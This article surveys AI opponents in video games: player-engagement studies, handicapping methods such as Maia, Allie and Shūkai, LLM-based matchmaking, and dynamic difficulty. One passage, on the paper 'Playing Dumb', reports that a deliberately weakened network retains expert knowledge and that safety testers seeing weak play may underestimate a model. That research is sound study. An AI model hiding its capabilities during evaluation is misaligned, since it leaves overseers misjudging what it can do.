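The first group studied a multiplayer racing game that introduced AI-powered opponents, which they compared with rule-based ones. The researchers did not decide who would race against the new opponents, and a simple comparison of play before and after could have picked up anything else that happened at the same time, such as a school holiday. They therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among unaffected players from the change among affected ones:

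effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before)

As an invented example, suppose that players who met the new opponents went from 10 races a week to 9, while players who didn't went from 10 to 12 because of the holiday. The estimated effect is the first group's change minus the second's, or −1 − 2 = −3 races a week. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new opponents. To make this more believable, the researchers also matched affected players with similar unaffected ones.

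On average, the AI opponents led people to play less and perform worse, which the researchers call a discouragement effect. They attributed this to more competitive races, which discouraged people from playing and held back their progress. They also found that the new opponents made the game more immersive, which encouraged people to play and improved their results, but evidently not enough to offset the effect of the added competition.

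Highly skilled players and those who raced for the competition were more receptive to the AI opponents. People played most against opponents about as good as themselves, as flow theory would predict, but performed best against weak ones. A studio that wants people to play more would therefore choose different opponents from one that wants them to get better results.

The researchers also found that engagement and performance were both highest when a moderate share of opponents were AI-powered, and lower when very few or very many were. This result concerns how often people met AI-powered opponents, not how strong those opponents were, so it is separate from the evidence about matching players' ability.

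### What happened when *PUBG* added weak bots

In *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, dozens of players land on one map and fight until a single player or team survives. A few years after the game's 2017 release, experienced players were eliminating newcomers so quickly that many of the newcomers gave up. In 2020, the developers began adding bots to some matches to give beginners opponents they could beat.

In *Interlopers or Catalysts?*, Yang, Wang and Qiu (2026) followed 3,798 players of the PC version for 36 weeks, from December 2019 to August 2020. They also used difference-in-differences, comparing players who met only humans with players who, after their first match with bots, played only in matches that included them. According to George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it*, players who met bots took part in 16.7% more games and spent 49.3% more time playing each week. They also played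 8.8% more games with friends and spent 27.7% more time doing so.

The bots were very weak. Yang and colleagues measured skill by the average distance from which a player eliminates opponents, and 92.5% of the people in their sample scored higher than the bots, which averaged under three metres. University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* understates the gap when it describes the bots as just a little worse than the average human. Players usually couldn't tell during a match which opponents were bots, but they could find out afterwards from the match records.

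The percentages make the effect sound larger than it was. Most people in the sample hardly played, and those who later met bots had averaged only about three minutes a week, including weeks when they didn't play. The gain was about two and a half minutes a week, or one extra game every four weeks. Yang and colleagues calculated the main percentages on a logarithmic scale, which is unreliable when so many weeks contain no play. When they used a different model to deal with this, they estimated a 78% increase in games instead of 16.7%. The direction of the result is more reliable than any one of these figures.

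The study period also included the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. The comparison group lived through the same lockdowns, which should remove much of the pandemic's effect from the estimates. When the researchers replaced their week-by-week adjustment with one based on confirmed cases in the United States, the estimated gains fell by roughly half.

A harder problem is that players were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Yang and colleagues checked the eight weeks before each player's first match with bots and found no sign that the groups were diverging in the share of games they played with friends. In the week of that first match, the share jumped by about 33 percentage points, then settled at 8 to 11 points above the comparison group. Part of the jump probably comes from the study's design, because players can only meet bots for the first time in a week when they play. The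 smaller but lasting difference in the later weeks is a better guide.

Yang and colleagues attribute the gains to confidence. They argue that a beginner who finally eliminates a few opponents feels more capable and more useful to a team, and so plays more and invites friends. But they inferred confidence, rather than measuring it directly, from how far away players' victims were and how often players helped teammates to a kill. Both might improve just because the targets were easier. Interviews with ten players give some further support, since all ten said they would be more likely to keep playing after a run of matches with eliminations than after a run without any.

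Playing time rose most among beginners, as the explanation predicts. On the logarithmic scale, it rose by about 55% for people who had been eliminating fewer opponents than the median player and by about 42% for the rest. Yang suggests that the better players benefit because beginners stay long enough to become worthy opponents. That is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that better players also enjoy facing opponents who are easy to eliminate.

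### Why the two results do not conflict

In the racing game, AI-powered opponents replaced rule-based ones, the competition became fiercer, and people played less. In *PUBG*, weak bots replaced some of the humans, the competition eased, and people played more. Both results are what one would expect if people were responding to how hard it was to do well.

A large experiment with only human opponents supports this reading. Online shooters often use skill-based matchmaking, which groups players of similar ability. Kerr (2024), in *Deprioritizing skill-based matchmaking turned Call of Duty into the bad place*, reports that in early 2024 Activision loosened this matching for half of the North American players of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III* without telling them. Fewer of them came back to the game than in the other half. According to PC Gamer's *Activision secretly experimented on 50% of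 Call of Duty players*, play fell across 90% of the skill range, and the top 10% were less affected. Activision ran and published the test itself, and it had an interest in defending its matchmaking system. But the company chose which players got the looser matching, which gives this evidence an advantage over the two studies of bots.

The strength of the opponents can therefore explain all three results, even if people don't dislike learned opponents as such. But the racing study can't rule out that dislike, because its scripted and learned opponents also differed in strength. Separating the two effects would take four groups of players, one for each combination of method (scripted or learned) and strength (weaker or stronger). If people gave up equally often against scripted and learned opponents that beat them equally often, learning would not be the cause. The *PUBG* study can't separate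 the effects either, because it had only one kind of bot. Yang and colleagues describe those bots as able to learn and adapt, but they cite a games news site rather than the developers.

Whether people believe an opponent is human may also affect how much they enjoy the game. *Game AI Not Fun?* (Ito, 2026) combined nine studies that compared playing against a human with playing against a computer. Responses such as enjoyment, motivation and excitement were on average 0.63 standard deviations higher with a human opponent, a medium to large difference. For motivation alone, the gap was 0.44. The largest differences came from two studies in which the human and computer opponents really were different, so some of the gap may reflect how the opponents played rather than what people believed about them. Still, *PUBG*'s bots may have succeeded partly because players took them for humans, which also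 raises the question of whether it is honest to let players think so.

### Who wants a stronger opponent?

A stronger opponent is an improvement for a player who wins nine matches out of ten, even on the invented curve. The skilled and competitive drivers in the racing study fit this description. Older racing games also drew complaints that they were too easy to win. Their computer-driven cars followed a fixed line and returned to it whenever the player pushed them off. Top Gear Singapore described races against them as a procession towards inevitable victory and "just a bit boring", and welcomed learned opponents for making the competition smarter and less predictable.

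Not every expert wants a hard fight, however. Activision's *Call of Duty Matchmaking Intel* (2024) explains why the company has not offered a standard mode that ignores skill. Its tests suggested that players of low and middling ability would avoid the mode, leaving experts to play only each other. Experts may be willing to join such a mode more because they like easy opponents than because they want equal ones.

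Better play can also be more convincing, which appeals to a wider group. In the racing game, AI opponents made play more immersive, which encouraged people to continue, but also more competitive, which discouraged them. One of the *PUBG* players whom Yang and colleagues interviewed had expected the bots to be boring and was surprised that "I still had to think and play well", even though those bots were weaker than nearly everyone in the sample. A learned opponent that could drive or fight like a person, while losing about as often as one, might be worth its cost to a studio for this reason alone.

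## How can a learned opponent be made beatable?

If a studio trains a strong opponent but wants customers to be able to beat it some of the time, it needs a handicap, a deliberate limit such as slower reactions or skipped actions. Almost any limit will lower the opponent's win rate, but opponents with the same win rate can play very differently. For example, one fighter might play flawlessly in half its matches and stand still in the other half, while another plays every match like a person as skilled as the customer. Both would win 50% of their matches against that customer, but only the second would provide competitive matches.

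A weakened opponent can therefore be too strong or too weak for the player, or about right on average and still seem strange. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) calls this the attenuation problem. Simple ways of weakening a program may not make it more like a weaker human.

### Slower reactions and skipped actions

In action games, the obvious advantage to remove is speed. Developers can delay the information that reaches the policy, let it make decisions less often, or discard some of the actions it chooses.

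As an invented example, a player in a fighting game uses three attacks equally often, which take 10, 18 and 26 frames to land. (A frame is one update of the picture, usually a sixtieth of a second.) An opponent with a 15-frame delay reacts too late to block the fastest attack but can answer the other two. If it carries out its answer with probability 0.8, it blocks 0.8 × 2/3 of all attacks, or 53%. Other settings give different results:

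| Delay | Chance of acting | Blocks 10-frame attack | Blocks 18-frame attack | Blocks 26-frame attack | Blocks overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 frames | 0.8 | 0% | 80% | 80% | 53% |
| 20 frames | 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 80% | 27% |
| None | 0.53 | 53% | 53% | 53% | 53% |

The opponents in the top and bottom rows block equally often but would feel different to fight. Against the one with the 15-frame delay, a player who notices that the fast attack always lands will stop using the other two, and the block rate will drop from 53% to zero. No attack always lands against the opponent without a delay. But it blocks about half of the quickest attacks, which most people could not react to in time, and stands still for half of the slow ones.

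The result also depends on how often the opponent decides. The example assumes one decision per attack. If the policy made a new decision on every frame, it would have three chances to block the 18-frame attack after its delay. It would miss all three with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%, so the same setting of 0.8 would hardly handicap it.

A reaction delay can make an opponent too weak if developers add it only after training. A policy trained with instant reactions may have learned to block at the last possible moment, and then even a short delay makes every block late. Training with the delay avoids this, but developers may then need a separate training run for each difficulty level.

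Noise is a cruder handicap because it replaces some of the opponent's chosen actions with random ones. A chess program that plays a random legal move every tenth turn will eventually give away its queen, then return to playing at grandmaster level.

### Shallower search and earlier checkpoints

Chess is the best game for testing whether weakened programs play like weaker people, because websites keep hundreds of millions of human games along with the players' ratings. For each of nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg took roughly 500,000 positions from games on the website Lichess and measured how often various programs chose the move the person had played.

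The researchers began with the usual handicap for chess programs, a limit on how many moves ahead the program looks. Lichess used it for the eight levels of its computer opponent. The researchers tested 15 versions of Stockfish, the leading chess program of the time, with different search depths. The versions matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Every version predicted strong players better than weak ones, and the deepest searches gave the best predictions even for fairly weak players. This suggests that a shallow search does not make Stockfish play like a beginner.

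The researchers also tested checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at earlier stages of training, as a handicap. These cost a studio almost nothing, because developers save them anyway. The researchers compared eight checkpoints of Leela, an open-source program that learned chess by self-play. The best one matched 46% of human moves, but none matched players at one level much better than players at another. One matched about 40% of moves whether the person was rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. A network partway through self-play training has different gaps from someone who learned chess from a friend or a book.

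Checkpoints could still work for a game in which the opponent is a monster, because nobody knows how an unskilled monster should fight. The mismatch matters more for a bot that stands in for a person.

### Copying players of a chosen rating

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's own solution, Maia, uses imitation learning. They kept the general design of Leela's network but trained it to predict the next human move instead of the best one. They trained nine versions, one for each rating band, on 12 million games each. Maia doesn't look ahead, because even a small amount of search made its predictions 5 to 10 percentage points worse. It matched 46% to 53% of moves, depending on the version and the players. Each version was most accurate for players close to the rating it had trained on.

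Each Maia nevertheless plays better than the people it copies. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* (Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues) compares the weakest version to a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes average out. Suppose 60% of these players find a sound move in a position and the other 40% are split among four different blunders. Maia picks the most popular move, so it plays the sound one every time. If the most popular move is a blunder, Maia always plays that instead, so it still makes the mistakes that players share.

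*Transcendence* (2024) reports that the same effect can make a model stronger. Its chess models outplayed the people whose games they had learned from when they strongly favoured their most likely moves. A developer who wants to restore the human mistakes can have the model choose moves at random, weighted by how often it predicts people would play them.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, did this with Allie, a model they trained on 91 million games. Allie predicts what move a person would play, how long they would think and when they would resign. The researchers tested several versions of Allie, along with Maia, in 7,483 fast games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The ratings below show how strongly each program played against people near the two ends of the skill range, and the Elo formula converts the gap between the program's rating and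 the person's into the person's expected score.

| Program | Rating against 1100-rated players | Their expected score | Rating against 2500-rated players | Their expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (closest version) | 1251 | 0.30 | 2138 | 0.89 |
| Allie without search | 1134 | 0.45 | 2136 | 0.89 |
| Allie with fixed search | 1180 | 0.39 | 2318 | 0.74 |
| Allie with adaptive search | 1196 | 0.37 | 2528 | 0.46 |

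Maia was too strong for beginners and much too weak for experts. Training it on stronger players might not have fixed the second problem. The researchers had no version of Maia trained on players above the 1900 band, but Allie had learned from stronger players too, and without search it did no better against experts. Strong players calculate before they move, and a program that copies their choices without calculating doesn't reproduce all of their strength.

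Adaptive search restores some of that calculation. Allie examines more continuations where it predicts that a person would think for longer, averaging 50 per move. Across all skill levels, its rating was off by an average of 49 points, compared with 80 for the version that always searched the same amount and 146 for Maia. But beginners had more even games against Allie without search.

One player praised Allie for making human mistakes, unlike "Stockfish level 1 making absurd mistakes". Others complained that it blundered late in the game, or paused for a long time when only one move made sense. They all knew they were playing a bot, which may have affected what they noticed.

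Maia's successors need only one network for all levels, because they take the players' ratings as an input. The first, Maia-2, learned from 169 million games (*Maia-2*, 2024). *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which matches 57.1% of moves on a test where Maia-2 matches 52.0% and the original Maia 51.6%. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that even the same amateur won't always play the same move in the same position, so no model can get close to 100%. Better prediction also doesn't guarantee a fairer game. Without search, Allie predicted human moves better than Maia did but lost to experts just as badly.

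Researchers can now copy individual players as well. *Matilda* (2026) describes an early method that needed at least 5,000 of a person's games and a recent one that needs about 20. It also describes a similar network for Go, which predicts human moves by strength and historical era.

### What a weak setting leaves intact

When Maia-2 blunders at a low skill setting, the network still contains information about threats. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Maia-2 blunders because it fails to detect them, using positions where it blunders at low settings and finds the best move at high ones. The paper trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal values. The classifiers were about 96% accurate at every skill setting.

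The researchers then retrained only the last layer, which turns those internal values into a choice of move. At the lowest settings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The test included only positions that the network could already solve at its higher settings, so the result doesn't show that the network keeps expert knowledge at beginner settings in every position. The researchers also trained a separate last layer for each concept, and each did much worse on positions involving other concepts.

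This is convenient for a game studio because one network can serve players of every skill level. Jiao and colleagues are more interested in what it implies for safety tests of AI models. A tester who sees only weak play may underestimate what the same model could do under other conditions.

### Shūkai: handicaps in a game with 100 million users

Most studios don't have an archive of human games like Lichess's. The developers of Shūkai, the learned opponent in Tencent's *Naruto Mobile*, had too few high-quality recordings of human play to train it on, so they used reinforcement learning to make a strong fighter and then limited it. *Advancing DRL Agents in Commercial Fighting Games* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed account of a handicapped learned opponent in a large commercial game.

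The game has more than 400 characters and therefore about 160,000 possible pairings. Training on all of them was impractical, so the team chose 50 characters of varying strength and trained one network to play them all. The network risked memorising those 50. A version that received the identity of both fighters lost 36% of its rating against unfamiliar characters. The released version receives the identity of its own character but only numbers describing the other fighter, such as health and the time left before a skill is ready again. Its rating hardly changed against unfamiliar characters.

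Shūkai's developers trained it in a league adapted from AlphaStar's. The main agent, which will face customers, has to beat every other agent in the league. A "main exploiter" fights only the current main agent and looks for its weaknesses. A "league exploiter" fights everyone, which adds variety. When an agent wins 80% of its matches or runs out of time, a frozen copy of it joins the pool of opponents. The main exploiter then restarts from scratch, and the league exploiter does so a quarter of the time.

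The main agent meets its most difficult opponents most often. If it beats an opponent with probability x, that opponent's weight in the draw is (1 − x)^p, where p controls how strongly the draw favours difficult matches. If p is 2, for example, an opponent that the main agent beats half the time has a weight of 0.25 and one that it beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.01, so the main agent meets the tougher opponent 25 times as often.

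In Shūkai's league, the league exploiter also receives both fighters' identities, so it improves quickly and gives the main agent better practice. After 70 hours, the main agent's rating was 22% higher than in a league where all the agents had the same kind of network. Each league used 12 GPUs and 9,000 CPU cores.

All of this makes Shūkai stronger and harder to exploit, which lets the developers decide where a beatable version will be weak. An opponent with an accidental weakness is easy for anyone who finds it and may be far too hard for everyone else.

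The developers then limited Shūkai's play. It makes decisions less often, to bring its reactions closer to a person's, and "action masks" rule out certain actions. Its three levels differ in the length of the delay and the probability that it carries out a chosen action, the same two settings as in the invented example. Players rated 0 to 600 face the beginner level, those rated up to 999 face the intermediate level, and those rated up to 1299 face the advanced level. The game's ratings go up to 2599, so Shūkai mostly plays people in the lower half of the scale.

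Shūkai's style depends on its reward. The team found that players were mostly balanced, cautious or aggressive, and wrote a reward for each type. The cautious version puts more weight on its own health, the aggressive one puts more on the other fighter's health and a quick win, and the balanced one balances the two. In more than 120,000 matches, the three versions behaved differently, but all were more cautious than experienced human players and timed their defensive skills more precisely.

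### Did Shūkai help players improve, or stay?

Shūkai has played more than 500 million matches. Its developers used a sample of 40 million to calculate how each level's rating changed over 30 days. The beginner level's rating fell by 9%, and the intermediate level's also fell. The paper is inconsistent about the advanced level, as the main text reports a rise while a caption describes the rating as maintained.

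The developers conclude that practice against Shūkai made the weaker players better. This is plausible, but the fall could have other causes. Players may have learned tricks that work only on Shūkai. Some of the weakest may have quit during the month, leaving better players behind. The developers chose not to use matches between humans as a baseline, because players differ so much in talent and experience. There is therefore no estimate of how much people would have improved without Shūkai. The percentages are also hard to interpret, since a fall of 9% is 54 points from a rating of 600 and 90 points from a rating of 1,000.

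The commercial result is an average gain of 4%, and at most 5%, in retention, the share of players who are still using the game after a given time. The developers say these figures come from an A/B test, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different groups of users, but they don't describe the test.

It is unclear whether the 4% gain is relative or in percentage points. The paper reports seven-day retention of over 20%. From a rate of 20%, a relative gain of 4% would raise retention to 20.8%, while a gain of 4 percentage points would raise it to 24%. The paper also doesn't report how many people took part, how long the test ran, or how uncertain the estimate is.

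The other group's opponents matter even more. If those players met a scripted bot of equal strength, the result would be good evidence for learning. If they met only humans, the gain might come from easier matches or shorter waits, and a simple scripted bot might have achieved as much. That is a serious possibility, given what weak bots did for *PUBG*. The people reporting the gain also built the system. But Tencent has kept using the system since 2022, and the team has since put it into two more fighting games in development, which would be unlikely if customers had hated it.

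### Difficulty that changes during play

Shūkai's levels follow a player's rating, while dynamic difficulty adjustment changes the challenge according to how the player is doing at the moment. A game can do this without changing the opponent's decisions, for example by handing out extra resources or speed, which raises questions of fairness.

A simple version can aim for any win rate. Suppose the game makes the opponent u rating points stronger after each win by the player and d points weaker after each loss. The opponent's rating settles, on average, where the two changes cancel out:

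p × u = (1 − p) × d, so p = d / (u + d)

where p is the player's chance of winning. With u = 30 and d = 70, the player ends up winning about 70% of the time.

Such a rule reacts to luck as well as skill. A player with a 70% chance of winning still loses two matches in a row 9% of the time, and the opponent then becomes 140 points weaker because of bad luck. Smaller steps would reduce this overreaction, but a struggling newcomer would have to lose more matches before the game became easy enough. More elaborate systems estimate each player's skill or habits, but *Minibal* (2026) notes that they need some history with the player. Games often have the least data on the players who most need an easy opponent.

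*Personalized Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* (2024) proposes a system of two learned agents. One imitates the player, and the other trains against the imitation and regularly replaces the player's current opponent. The system targets a particular person's habits instead of a general skill level. But an agent that trains only to beat a copy of one player may become too good at beating that player.

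### A language model as matchmaker

A studio can train many agents and choose among them instead of weakening one. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this for *Street Fighter II* in *Enhancing Player Enjoyment with a Two-Tier DRL and LLM-Based Agent System*. They doubted that Shūkai's methods would transfer to a traditional fighting game, because each skill in *Naruto Mobile* takes a single button press, while *Street Fighter II* requires precisely timed sequences.

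The lower tier of their system is a pool of learned opponents whose different styles again come from the reward. The special-move agent earns 10 points for each complex attack it performs. The defensive agent earns the same for firing projectiles, plus a little for keeping its distance. The "newbie" agent loses 30 points for every special move, so it learns to fight without them. This handicap is appealing because the agent has practised within its limits, rather than having good actions taken away at random.

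Wang and colleagues trained their agents against a mixture of 30% scripted opponents and 70% earlier versions of the agent. Agents that fought only the game's original scripted opponents tended to memorise a fixed sequence of buttons, since the same inputs always led to the same result, while agents trained only by self-play could get stuck repeating one kick. The finished agents still had trouble with players who attacked from a distance, so a customer could beat a supposedly hard agent by throwing projectiles.

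In the upper tier, a language model picks the next opponent. It receives the player's win rate, current streak, number of special moves, previous opponents and any comments the player has typed. It is instructed to let the player win while keeping the match challenging, and to vary the opponents.

Six people tested the system. Each played five matches against opponents that the language model had chosen and five against opponents drawn at random from the same pool. They rated the chosen opponents higher for enjoyment and suitable difficulty, and about the same for variety. Wang and colleagues report a gain in enjoyment of about 43%, but with so few people they ran no tests of statistical significance. Random choice is also a weak baseline. A rule like the one above, which needs only a record of wins and losses, might have done as well without keeping players waiting. The language model took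 so long to choose that the researchers added a pause of one to two minutes before the random matches to keep the comparison fair.

A further doubt comes from an example in the paper's appendix, in which a player on a winning streak complains that the last match was "too simple". The language model generates reasoning that this player needs a harder opponent with a different style, but then selects the same agent, playing the same character, as in that match.

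Other evidence on whether adjustment makes games more enjoyable is mixed. *Personalized Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* cites a study by Hagelbäck and Johansson in which players reported more enjoyment against an opponent that adapted to their performance. But changing the target margin of Cutting and colleagues' board-game opponent, which also adapted as it played, had no detectable effect on enjoyment. According to *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment via Dynamic Scripting*, most experiments have involved strategy games, puzzles, exercise games or long sessions. Much less is known about short, repeated fights, which leave little time for the system to learn about the player or for the player to notice a change.

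### Do players resent hidden adjustment?

Many players object to a game that secretly changes its difficulty, because a victory means less if the opponent was holding back. They may also suspect the company's motives when money is involved. In November 2020, players sued Electronic Arts. PC Gamer's *FIFA 'dynamic difficulty' lawsuit dropped after plaintiffs talk to EA's engineers* reports their allegation that modes such as *FIFA Ultimate Team* secretly made footballers perform below their listed abilities, so that customers would buy packs in the hope of finding better footballers.

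EA replied in *Fair Play and Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* that it owned a patent for such technology but had never used it in its *FIFA*, *Madden* or *NHL* games. The players dropped the case after receiving technical details and speaking to EA's engineers. Their suspicion was still understandable. A related patent application by Aghdaie, Kolen and colleagues (2018), *Realtime Dynamic Modification and Optimization of Gameplay Parameters*, describes adjustments that users may be unable to detect. *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025), which studies revenue as well as retention, describes difficulty as one of the most significant levers available to a games company.

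Players who know about the adjustment can also exploit it. Under the rule that aims for a 70% win rate, the opponent's rating settles about 147 points below the player's. A player who deliberately loses three unimportant matches lowers the opponent's rating by another 210 points, which raises their chance of winning the next match to about 89%. Losing on purpose therefore makes sense if the next match carries a valuable prize.

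The usual defence of adjusting difficulty is that it helps the player. GamesIndustry.biz's *'Dynamic Difficulty' loot box lawsuit against EA dropped* reports that EA's stated aim is to prevent boredom and frustration. This defence is reasonable for a solo campaign, where an easier fight harms nobody else, but much weaker for a ranked match or a game that sells advantages. EA itself has ruled out using the technology to help or hinder players in online multiplayer. Studios can prevent deliberate losing more easily than resentment, by keeping the difficulty fixed in any match with a prize or giving smaller prizes for beating easier opponents.

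Telling players about the adjustment would end the secrecy, but the studies that Ito combined suggest that players may enjoy the game less if this also reveals that the opponent is a computer. Shūkai's developers wanted their opponent to behave enough like a person to "avoid detection by the players", so they had a reason not to announce it. *Street Fighter 6* is open about adjustment, since players who want an easier match can choose a lower-ranked V-Rival themselves.

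## Why do players and designers need predictable opponents?

An opponent with a suitable win rate can still be unpleasant to fight if players can't work out what it is doing. Players benefit from readability, which is how easily they can tell what an opponent is doing and will do next. Designers need authorial control, which is the ability to decide and change specific behaviour, and this requires being able to predict what a change will do. Hand-written rules help with both readability and control but don't guarantee either.

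### Learning an enemy's habits

In *Good AI is Predictable*, Steckly (2016) argues that an enemy should generally do what the player expects. The enemies in *Mario* games are completely predictable, but players still have to time their jumps. In a more complicated game, players may know what an enemy will do next and still not find the perfect response.

Predictability also makes bold plans possible. Suppose a plan to rob a guarded house has four steps, and each depends on a guard reacting as the player expects. If guards react as expected 95% of the time, the whole plan works 81% of the time. At 70%, it works only 24% of the time, and the player does better to sneak around the guards. Steckly objects to unpredictable enemies because they encourage this caution, which most players find boring.

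Players can also trick an enemy whose reactions they know, for example by throwing something noisy to draw a guard away from a door. This makes the player feel clever, unless the trick keeps working on the same guard.

Erratic opponents can make a game less fun. In Skarupke's example, *Really Bad Chess*, the computer sometimes failed to recapture when the player started a queen trade. The player could then retreat their queen and keep a huge advantage. Skarupke started to play for such lapses, which was less fun than playing chess but hard to resist in a difficult position.

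Reinforcement learning tends to remove the habits that players could learn, because an opponent with habits loses more often. Suppose a swordsman attacks high 80% of the time and low 20% of the time, and the player can block only one height. A player who spots the pattern can block high every time and stop 80% of the attacks. If the swordsman earns reward for landing hits, training against such players pushes it towards an even split, where the player stops 50% of attacks whatever they do. An even split is good play in a competitive fighting game, but in a story campaign it removes a pattern the player could have learned.

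### Shouts, gestures and warnings

Designers often announce an attack with a warning animation. Suppose a giant raises its club for 40 frames before it strikes. A player who needs 15 frames to notice and 15 to roll clear has 10 frames to spare. If the giant raised its club for only 25 frames, the same player would have to guess. The warning is usually part of the attack, so it remains even if a trained policy chooses the attack. But a policy rewarded for landing hits will favour the attacks that give the least warning.

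Developers also use "barks", short spoken lines that tell the player what a character is doing or has noticed. The shooter *Halo* (2001) relied on them heavily. *The Illusion of Intelligence*, a 2002 conference talk about the game by Butcher and Griesemer, reports 5,147 recorded lines for 12 speaking characters. The lines had no effect on the fight, but they helped players follow it, as did the enemies' posture and gestures. Butcher and Griesemer's team at the studio Bungie also rejected hidden states, internal conditions that would change an enemy's behaviour without any outward sign.

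Players missed even obvious signals. In *Halo*, small aliens called Grunts run away when one of their leaders, an Elite, dies. At first nobody noticed, so the designers kept exaggerating the reaction. In the finished game every Grunt fled every time, screaming and waving its arms, and half the time one of them shouted that the leader was dead. One of the designers still estimated that fewer than a third of players made the connection. Damian Isla, who worked on the sequels, gave similar advice, according to Game Developer. He thought programmers of shooters should forget about subtlety because players can't follow small details in a frantic firefight.

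Barks are easy to add to a scripted opponent because the program has a named state or branch for each activity. When a guard enters its chase state, the game can play "He's getting away!" A single trained policy has no such state, so the developers would have to infer from its movements what it was doing, and the line might be wrong. They could avoid this by using a behaviour tree to choose among learned skills, since the tree's branches would still have names. Jacob and colleagues also mention a method that generates explanations in ordinary language. These explanations are useful to players but may not give the real cause of the behaviour. Studios already use barks to make simple decisions look like complex reasoning, which makes this less of a problem.

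### The *Halo* playtests

Bungie tested *Halo* on groups of 25 to 35 people who had never played it and were not especially keen gamers. They played for an hour and then filled in a survey. Butcher and Griesemer compare the answers from a test with weak enemies and a test with tough ones:

| Players' answer | Weak enemies | Tough enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Too hard | 12% | 7% |
| About right | 52% | 92% |
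| Too easy | 36% | 0% |
| Very intelligent | 8% | 43% |
| Somewhat intelligent | 72% | 57% |
| Not intelligent | 20% | 0% |

If the groups were of the usual size, two or three people called the weak enemies very intelligent, compared with 11 to 15 for the tough ones. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The drop in "too hard" responses amounts to one or two people, which is too small to mean much.

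Butcher and Griesemer present these figures under the heading "Lifespan" and sum them up as "Tougher = Smarter". An enemy that survives longer has time to take cover, shout and throw a grenade, so players see more of what it can do. Players may also assume that anything hard to kill is clever. The survey can't separate these explanations, and the team may have changed other things between the tests. Still, the result suggests a studio can make enemies seem much more intelligent without improving their decisions, which weakens one reason for training a policy.

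Bungie's testers also misread a feature meant to help them. Early enemies paused briefly between seeing the player and reacting, so that the player could attack first or retreat. The testers thought the pause was a bug that made the enemies look stupid, so Bungie removed it. Wu (2007) notes in *Teaming Up with Halo's AI* that the studio later restored the pause for one kind of enemy, the Jackal snipers in *Halo 3*. Wu thought this made one of the most frustrating parts of *Halo 2* far more enjoyable. Players may welcome the pause in a sniper they haven't spotted yet, even if it looks stupid in a soldier across the room.

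### When predictable enemies become stale

An enemy that always does the same thing eventually stops being interesting. A Los Angeles Times interview about game AI included the advice "Don't make your AI too predictable", because repetition "gets boring very fast". It also included warnings against arbitrary behaviour and against complexity that players won't appreciate.

Predictable enemies can also look foolish. In the role-playing game *Skyrim*, players can put a bucket over a character's head. Steckly cites this as manipulation so easy that it makes the character look stupid without making the player feel smart. Designers therefore have to find the obvious tricks during playtesting and limit how often they work.

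*Halo*'s designers wanted enemies to be unpredictable as well as understandable. Butcher and Griesemer explain that the team rejected randomness and relied instead on the unpredictability of the player and the situation. For example, an enemy scores possible firing positions by line of sight, distance, nearby cover and the positions of other characters. The rule stays the same, but the enemy moves somewhere different when the fight develops differently. Players can learn the rule without knowing in advance how the fight will go.

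*Halo 3* used a little randomness to trigger large changes in behaviour. A Brute, a large alien, may go berserk and charge when the player shoots off its armour. The chance depends on conditions such as how far away the player is. Once it charges, players know that it will attack with its fists if they let it get close.

These arguments apply less to opponents that stand in for human players. Steckly makes an exception for them because a human *StarCraft* player's reasons aren't always clear either. Most learned opponents in racing and fighting games play this role, so players have less reason to demand that these opponents signal their intentions.

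### Shortening the guard's chase

Suppose a designer thinks the guard chases for too long and wants it to give up after 15 seconds without seeing the player, instead of 30. A programmer changes one number in the state machine. If the guard loses sight of the player 15 seconds into the level and glimpses an elbow at 40 seconds, the old version chases without a break until 70 seconds. The new version gives up at 30 seconds, resumes the chase at 40, and gives up again at 55. The designer may not have wanted two short chases, but anyone can work out the result on paper and check it within a minute.

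In a trained policy, there may be no number to change. The developers could add a term to the reward:

new reward = old reward − c for each second of chasing after the player has been out of sight for 15 seconds

They then have to choose c and retrain. Suppose catching the player is worth 1, and chasing a hidden player gives the guard a 2% chance of a catch each second. Another second of chasing is then worth about 0.02, ignoring any later benefits. If c is 0.01, the guard still chases as before, but if c is 0.05, giving up is better, provided the guard has learned something else to do.

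Skarupke describes several ways this could go wrong. Other rewards may outweigh the new penalty. The guard may have learned no alternative to chasing, so it continues however large the penalty is. It may also stop chasing altogether, because the same weights control it in the 14th second of a chase and the 16th, and training that discourages chasing at one point can discourage it at the other. The reward program also needs a definition of chasing. If it counts only movement within 10 metres of the player, the guard might learn to follow at 11 metres.

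The retrained guard also needs more testing. If a designer changes the timer, testers mainly have to check how chases end. Retraining can alter any of the weights, so the guard might also behave differently in situations unrelated to the request, such as on stairs or at doors.

The developers could instead put a scripted limit around the policy, so that a behaviour tree takes over after 15 seconds and sends the guard back to its patrol. The designer could then change when the chase ends without retraining, but not how the guard chases. Researchers have also built tools for steering trained agents. These options make a learned opponent easier to adjust than a single network trained on a single reward, but hand-written rules remain the simplest way to meet this kind of request.

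### What 17 developers said in 2020

The interviews by Jacob and colleagues show how much developers cared about control when reinforcement learning was starting to reach commercial games. Seven of the 17 interviewees worked at large studios, four at independent studios and six at industrial research labs. The researchers recruited them by snowball sampling, in which participants suggest others, and recorded more than 21 hours of conversation. The interviewees in labs used machine learning on commercial games, but their employers expected demonstrations rather than finished products.

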